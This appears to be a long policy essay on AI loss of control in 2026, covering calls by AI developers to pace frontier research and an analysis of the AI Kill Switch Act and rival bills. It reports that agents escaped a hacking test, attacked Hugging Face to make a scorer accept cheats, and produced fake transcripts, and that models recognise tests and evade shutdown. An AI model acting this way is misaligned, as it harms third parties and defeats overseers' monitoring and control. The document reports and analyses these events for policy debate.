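He admits that his proposal wouldn't prevent every bad outcome. It is meant to keep AI systems correctable while society experiments with them. He asks only that people be able to reverse changes to the system, since reversing all its effects would be unrealistic. For example, restoring last year's software wouldn't reopen a shop that had closed because of a mistaken tax bill.

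This limit matters even more for gradual disempowerment, because much of the change happens outside the AI system. Restoring old software wouldn't bring back retired tax inspectors, just as switching off the waterworks agent wouldn't bring back people who could run the pumps.

A government could apply the same principles to itself. It could keep enough trained inspectors to do essential work without AI, let each transfer of authority to AI expire unless parliament renewed it, and keep raising much of its revenue from citizens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest related measures, including limits on AI's autonomy, taxes on the revenue it generates and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They warn that such limits usually have drawbacks, and that the greater the drawbacks, the more reason companies and governments have to get around the limits. A country that adopted such limits alone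 might also fall behind its rivals. They think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

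## AI developers and their staff ask for a slower pace, 2026

In 2026, many of the engineers who build the most capable models asked governments to help slow their own work. They feared that people would lose control of AI quickly, rather than slowly as Kulveit and colleagues had feared. After an incident in July, they could cite a real example.

That month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, whose website developers use to store and share code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then found that its own agents were responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, each published a report on the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports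 that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They were trying to make the test's scoring program accept cheats, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents attacked a company to get a better test score, which is more like Bostrom's paperclip factory than a rebellion.

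That summer and autumn, Anthropic and Google also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

### A letter, a resignation and an essay

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted a way to slow down together, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

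Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. So did Anca Dragan, who helped devise the off-switch game and now leads AI safety and alignment at Google. By early August the list had 1,324 names, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The signatories did not fully agree, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording, so the letter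 wasn't quite a staff revolt.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, was much blunter. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. According to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, he had moved to Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety. On 8 September, after four months there, he resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

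Some of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Four days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive published an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

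1. Each leading company would give independent evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

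Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. Within hours, Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with him, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

Former employees then made the argument to legislators. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast the future of AI for OpenAI and resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. On 5 October he spoke to the New York City Council, along with Coxon and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, Stan's 2026 report on the hearing, takes its title from Coxon's testimony. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta couldn't give the council any figure for the worst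 case.

### Three reasons for wanting more time

The letter, the essay and the testimony all give automated AI research as a reason to slow down. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last. I. J. Good described this idea in 1965, but the engineers' worry doesn't depend on his ultraintelligent machine, only on models improving faster than the methods for understanding and controlling them. Amodei wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo guessed that there was a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

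In one example of automated research, Anthropic said in October that its Claude Mythos 5 model had designed better quantum circuits by proposing a design, getting a score from an automatic evaluator and trying again. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, nobody intervened between rounds, and some of the circuits were about ten times better than published ones. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and this kind of research is the easiest to automate because a computer can check every attempt.

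A second reason is that engineers increasingly learn what their systems are doing from the systems themselves. Kokotajlo quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Selsam also said he struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations. Coxon told the New York council that AI writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Kokotajlo said people are now like managers of AI employees. After automation, he said, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on AI-written reports about work that kept getting faster.

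The waterworks engineer had the same problem, but these engineers also have to decide whether the agent is safe to use. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined in the Hugging Face case were fake. The investigators spotted the fakes, but they were looking because there had been an attack. An engineer doing routine work has much less reason to doubt what she reads. If engineers hand over the checking, that passive loss of control makes an active loss harder to notice.

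The third reason is competition. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to race or someone less careful would get there first. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him calling this a "hubristic gamble". Any company that believes its rivals are less careful has a reason to continue, even if every company would prefer to slow down.

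AI companies are in a similar position to the two rival countries that considered handing their decisions to AI. Amodei's evaluators would make an agreement between companies easier to keep, because they could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping to it. But a company that expected automated research to put the winner permanently ahead would still be tempted to break the agreement just before the race ended.

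### What the time is for

Hardly any of these people want to give up on AI. The letter opens with the claim that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". Amodei repeated the hopes he had expressed in "Machines of Loving Grace" and gave personal reasons for them. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

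Coxon went further than the letter, saying that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, though he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more likely. Kokotajlo wanted the companies to move computing power away from automating research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to about 10%. Research would then have a fifth of the computing power it has now, while everything else, including safety work and services for customers, would have 1.8 times as much. His proposal would delay new models but might spread the benefits of existing ones faster.

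If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, slowing down by a year or two would also mean that some patients die before a cure arrives. He thinks the delay would be worth it because researchers could use the time to study today's models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In 2023, when other people called for a pause, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Bostrom gave much the same reason for pausing only when a powerful system is nearly ready.

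Kokotajlo's testimony casts some doubt on this. He said that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests will soon be almost no guide to what they would do elsewhere. He also said it was becoming harder to follow their reasoning by reading it. According to him, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. Bostrom's treacherous turn poses the same difficulty, and an extra year of testing wouldn't remove it. This seems to be more a reason to spend the time examining the inside of models, which Amodei also wants, than a reason not to slow down.

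### Do most AI researchers agree?

The signatures don't settle this. The people who signed the letter are not a random sample of those who could have, and it asked for little enough that Sawyer could sign it. The witnesses in New York were even less typical, since all three had left their companies, and people who think their employer is being reckless are more likely to resign.

A survey by the research group AI Impacts is broader, although it dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. Different participants answered different versions of a question about catastrophe. In one version, they estimated the probability of future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of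 the human species, and the median answer was 5%. In another, they estimated the probability of human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing such an outcome, and the median was 10%.

The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. It was twice as high, which suggests that the wording affects the answers a lot and that the exact numbers are unreliable. The answers do show that in 2023 many researchers took the danger seriously, but few were as worried as Coxon or Turner.

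The 2023 survey also asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed than the current one, 27% the current speed and 38% a faster one, so there was no majority for slowing down. The letter's signatories may still be right, and researchers may have changed their minds since, because the survey came before any AI agent had attacked a company on its own initiative. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% of the American public thought AI was developing too fast.

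### The case against slowing down

Some researchers doubt that AI can speed ahead in the way the letter warns about. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the outside world already limits how fast AI can develop. The two discuss self-driving cars, which have to make mistakes on real roads before they can learn from them. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. Thorstad's bottlenecks lead to a similar conclusion, and if he and Narayanan are right, no special measures are needed to slow AI down.

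This argument is strong for cars, medicine and most of the economy, but weaker for programming, mathematics and hacking, where a computer can often check the results in seconds. Those skills matter most for building AI and for breaking out of tests, so AI could become dangerous in these fields well before it could run a hospital.

The most common political objection to a slower pace is competition with China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China, and President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China and protect models against theft.

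But his own figures support the objection. He hopes for "an extra year or two", and in November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only America slowed down for that long, it would lose its lead. His plan therefore needs export controls that work better than they have so far, or an agreement with China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

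Other critics question the companies' motives. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's second essay "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays his argument that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Le Pogam also thinks that if only the richest companies can afford to follow the rules, they would be able to write them and shut out newcomers.

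There was some evidence for this suspicion. In October, a leaked draft law from Anthropic would have overridden so many state laws that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, didn't think it clearly better than no law at all (Mowshowitz, 2026). By the end of November, Amodei was saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states would be free to exceed. Rules for only the most powerful models would also not apply to a company like Le Pogam's unless it tried to build one.

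The timing of the second essay also didn't help. Amodei published it 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, it also advertises the product's power. Coxon, who insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", is harder to dismiss as a promoter. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his shares. That is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong. A senior House Democrat told Solender (2026), for *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

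Distrust of the companies can also be a reason to regulate them. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive showed why Congress had to pass laws instead of trusting technology companies to police themselves. Kokotajlo suggested a test of whether the companies are serious. If they are really pacing themselves, measured progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI will slow. As of 30 September, he said, it hadn't.

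Mowshowitz thinks the companies' plans fall far short of what is needed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Amodei gives no reason for his claim that careful developers can build AI safely. He also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong, which makes its promise to stop in that case hard to rely on.

### What the companies had done by December

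In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security measures and gained access to the internet. The company said the pause had weakened its position against competitors. The same month, Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety.

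On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

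Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, although safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a simple calculation shows what he means. Suppose a company always uses its newest model to build the next one, and can't start until the wait is over. The number of new models it can build in a year is then 365 divided by the building time plus the wait:

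| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 a year | 3.5 a year | 2.0 a year |
| 10 days | 36.5 a year | 15.2 a year | 3.7 a year |

As long as building a model takes months, a 14-day wait hardly matters. If automated research cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait would more than halve the rate at which models are built, and a 90-day wait would keep that rate below today's. The rule therefore mainly protects against a sudden acceleration. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the commentator Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to it. The calculation assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that the company can't get far with its older models during the wait.

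Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before a system passes each threshold. They argued that even an AI designed to follow instructions could become hard to control if people no longer understood its decisions. Wiener made the same point in 1960. There is no agreed way to measure how far a system exceeds human intelligence, and regulators would need one to apply such a limit.

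Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, and OpenAI had promised to admit them. But Mowshowitz wrote in early December that neither company was giving evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. This weakens the step the others depend on, since companies will hesitate to slow down if they can't check whether their rivals are slowing down too.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A Google manager had said in September that they were seeing early signs of AI improving itself. A six-week delay at Anthropic does little to slow AI development if its competitors carry on. Amodei accepted this and wrote that only a law could make all the companies comply.

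## The AI Kill Switch Act in the United States Congress, 2026

By the time Amodei wrote that only a law could make all the companies comply, members of Congress had proposed several such laws but passed none. Of these, the AI Kill Switch Act deals most directly with losing control of AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the government order them to do so, but it wouldn't slow anyone's research.

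### What the bill requires

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 House bill, covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at current US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year.

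If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before the bill covered the resulting system, whereas the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations doesn't depend on prices. The revenue test would also exempt a company that had spent a billion dollars developing a superintelligence but hadn't sold anything, though that company might be the most worrying. The Secretary could correct both problems by changing the definitions.

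A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the system from running
- cut off its users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down completely.

The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The company would operate the switch itself. As the Turkish news agency Anadolu explains, officials would have no button to press and no direct access to the company's servers.

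The government could order a company to act after any of these incidents:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

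A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. If the Secretary determined that an incident had occurred, he could order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. For example, if the waterworks agent ran on a covered model and hid some of its chlorine readings from a monitoring program, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the town's account without cutting off the model's millions of other users. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn the town, and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

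Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it might prefer to pay the fine for a while, though the government could also ask a court to intervene. A more serious weakness is that a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for minor lapses, such as a late form, but it could also excuse a company whose switch failed in an emergency. The bill also doesn't require companies to practise using the switch, although the Secretary might add this by regulation.

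### Would it have applied to the July breach?

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors claim that the bill addresses the problems caused by two recent incidents: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and another incident involving two Anthropic models. It is doubtful that either incident would have triggered the law.

One of the models in the attack was still in internal testing, and it is unclear whether the bill would cover such a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. A company must offer a covered system to others before the law applies to the company, but the definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of the computing power. Once OpenAI qualified because of a product it sells, the government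 could argue that the company's duties extended to its unreleased models.

The exemption for testing is a bigger obstacle. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its faults. OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

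The government's lawyers could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents were still trying to pass the test, and that the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it doesn't define or require to be controlled. OpenAI would probably have the better argument. Anadolu also concluded that the breach was a warning about such systems and wouldn't necessarily have activated the law.

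If a court rejected the exemption, the government would still have to show that the agents had pursued an unintended goal or met one of the other conditions. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that by most accounts the system did what people had directed it to do. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. Samuel would probably have called the attack a subsidiary intention of the programmers. But escaping from the test environment could count as evading safety restrictions or monitoring, so the government's case looks stronger on that condition.

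An order would also have come too late. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI's report to Homeland Security would have been due by 4 August, three weeks after the attack. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents if it had known what they were doing, but it lacked an alarm, a problem Wiener had warned of in 1960.

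In the other case, in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) complained that the government had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" and had no milder options.

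The complaint is fair, but it isn't clear that his bill would have helped. The bill allows an emergency order only after an incident, whereas the danger in June was what people might do with the models. As far as the public knows, neither model had hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. The Commerce Department would presumably have had to improvise again.

Exempting testing makes sense because researchers try to get models to resist shutdown or deceive people, and companies might test less if every such result became an official incident. But Congress could limit the exemption to what happens inside the test environment, and count it as an incident when a model enters a computer that the tester has no permission to use. This would cover the July breach without discouraging ordinary tests.

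The definition of loss of control is also too broad. It sets no threshold for how serious an unintended goal must be or how hard the system must be to stop. The video-game agent that missed the coin by going to the wrong place would have met the definition if it had cost enough to build and had made the mistake outside a test. The International AI Safety Report's stricter definition would exclude such a mistake. Lieu's bill can therefore treat a harmless error as loss of control while exempting an attack on a real company. The bill also doesn't count passive loss of control, although its provision on backup systems could help a town whose workers no longer knew how to run its pumps.

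### California's laws and the rival bills

In 2024, California's legislature had already passed a bill, SB 1047, that required a kill switch. Before training one of the most expensive models, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down, so the requirement would have covered models that weren't on sale. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought that regulating models by size could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

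In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which doesn't require a kill switch. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, wanted companies to publish their plans for assessing catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025). SB 53 is more careful than Lieu's bill about testing in one respect. If a model deceives its developer to evade controls, the law exempts the incident only when it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

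In the US Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a simpler kill switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would have required companies to install a switch and decide when to use it, but the government could not have ordered a shutdown. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to move the bill forward by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

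Lieu's thresholds partly answer Paul, since few makers of prescription software would earn $500 million from it. But many such tools run on a larger company's model and would stop working if that company shut the model down. A hospital that relies on one would need a backup just as much as the town with the waterworks would.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as Lieu's bill. Their bill focuses more on prevention. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, let outsiders evaluate them and report serious incidents. It also includes an emergency power. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, so the government wouldn't have to wait for an incident. A developer could ask for a quick hearing, where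 the government would have to justify the order. No federal official could use another law to restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, so the improvised export controls of June might have been illegal under the act. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and also called for a pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities from other systems, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. People who broke the law could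 go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains would dissolve them permanently.

Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes Sanders's office as saying the ban would also cover systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Some existing models have avoided shutdown in experiments, apparently out of confusion. Depending on how the agency interpreted "subverting", the ban might cover models that people already use every day, long before anyone built a superintelligence.

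### What legislators fear and hope for

Some members of Congress were worried before July. In April, a House subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", shortly after Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. According to AP, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether people might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Dave Min, a California Democrat, was more concerned about what would happen to ordinary people in members' districts, and feared that "we're going to have a revolution on our hands".

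John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that AI might conclude that killing was immoral and refuse to let American forces kill. To him, a machine with a conscience, like the kind Müller and Cannon had imagined, would itself be a control problem.

Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, hoped AI would cure diseases and help the economy. But he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible rules, and imagined finding ten years later that "the house is on fire". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said one company's automated manufacturing was the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen, and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

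By September, after the breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation, more of the discussion was about catastrophe. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the situation "scary stuff" on television, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Kennedy worried that self-improving AI systems could move beyond effective human control. Sanders said the companies' own leaders admit they don't fully understand the technology. Common Dreams quotes his conclusion that it is "irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward".

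Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, gave the most detailed account of his reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's model had no malice and "was just trying to finish its homework", which he thought should frighten people more. He said that if he gave his son $4 for milk that cost $5, the boy would come home without any, but an AI agent might rob a bank to make up the difference. This is a small-scale version of Bostrom's argument, and Gallow would object that robbing a bank is a slow and risky way to get milk. But the agents in July did break into a company to do well on a test. Lieu thought they were looking for the answers, though investigators reported two weeks later that the agents had focused mostly on the scoring program.

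Lieu also wants America to lead in AI, and argues that kill switches would help, just as brakes let cars go fast. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs the AI Policy Network, made the same comparison when he endorsed the bill. He said developers who can shut down their agents will release products sooner and win customers in riskier markets. Moran, who also supports the bill, said, "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should."

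The comparison makes sense for a bank or hospital choosing an AI agent, because the buyer would want to be able to stop it. It is less convincing for the whole industry. Drivers brake on every journey and know roughly how far a car will travel before it stops, but a company may never have tried to shut down a model that thousands of businesses depend on.

### An order could come too late or be misused

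Thierer considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. Supporters can reply that companies would still have to maintain a switch, which they could use at any time without an order. Some of the triggers, such as hiding information from a monitor, might also occur before anyone is hurt, though someone would still have to notice them.

Lieu mentions the kill switches on jet skis, which work differently from the one in his bill. A cord connects a jet ski's switch to the rider, so the engine stops if she falls off, even if nobody sees it happen. The equivalent for AI agents might be a system that cuts off their computing power unless a separate monitor keeps confirming that they are still inside the test environment. The bill would allow a company to build this but wouldn't require it.

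Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates would rather require monitoring than a kill switch. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports Gates's view that AI systems can't yet take over computers and resist being shut down. He seems right that they lacked this ability in July. Still, the best time to install a kill switch is while models can't resist it. DW notes that models may one day be able to get around one, and the bill is based on the assumption that they won't be.

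The opposite fear is that an official would use the power too readily. Thierer calls a mandatory kill switch over communications technology extraordinarily dangerous if a government abuses it, and sees it as a threat to free speech. In 2010, American legislators considered a similar emergency power over the internet but dropped it, partly because of such concerns.

Lieu's bill has some protections. An order must be proportionate, Congress must receive a report, and a company can go to court. But AI systems constantly do unintended things, and the bill defines loss of control so broadly that a Secretary who disliked a company could probably find an incident to justify an order. The order would stay in force while the company appealed. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to justify an order at a quick hearing, which seems a better protection. Congress could add this requirement to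 Lieu's bill without giving up the power to act fast.

### Open models and competition with China

An order to a company also has no effect on copies that the company doesn't control. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, change it and run it on their own computers. Lieu told CNBC that his bill, as written, wouldn't affect such models and called them "a difficult problem", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). One of the best open-weight models, Kimi K3, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

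The same limit applies to a model that gets hold of its own weights. The bill counts this as loss of control, but if the model had already copied itself to a server in another country, its developer could shut down only the original. The threat of an order would be most useful before the model copied itself. For open-weight models, Congress would need different measures, such as rules for the cloud companies that run them or tests before a developer releases the weights.

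Thierer's economic objection is that American rules could put American developers at a disadvantage because the rules don't bind Chinese developers. He compares AI to commercial drones. In his account, years of approvals and paperwork held American drone companies back while China came to dominate the market. He also thinks companies might meet the legal minimum and then stop competing to be safer, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety".

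This argument is stronger against a long approval process than against a kill switch. Lieu's bill doesn't require permission to train or release a model, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can usually stop it already, as Anthropic showed in June. The objection applies much more strongly to Sanders's ban. If only America obeyed it, a Chinese company could build superintelligence instead. His bill would therefore direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building it.

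But even a cheap kill switch could drive foreign customers away from American companies. After the restrictions in June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A foreign bank might prefer a weaker Chinese open-weight model that Washington can't turn off. One answer may be that Washington has already shown it can cut off foreign users without a special law. A published procedure with a right of appeal would at least tell customers when to expect a cutoff.

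President Trump has said he favours kill switches, but warned that burdensome rules could cause America to lose the technology race. His administration has generally encouraged companies to regulate themselves. It also fought a Utah Republican's state bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate. Trump's support for kill switches in principle is therefore weak evidence that he would sign Lieu's bill.

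Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called in September for urgent talks with China on safety rules and testing. Later that month, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). An incident channel could help where a kill switch can't, for example if an American model copied itself onto Chinese computers. But it doesn't commit either country to build or use a switch, so it does little to reassure legislators who fear falling behind.

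### What the new Congress may change

In early December, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November elections and the new Congress in January. Kennedy had told Everett and Gold that Congress probably couldn't pass any AI bill in that period (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). If the House and Senate don't both pass the bill before the new Congress begins, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

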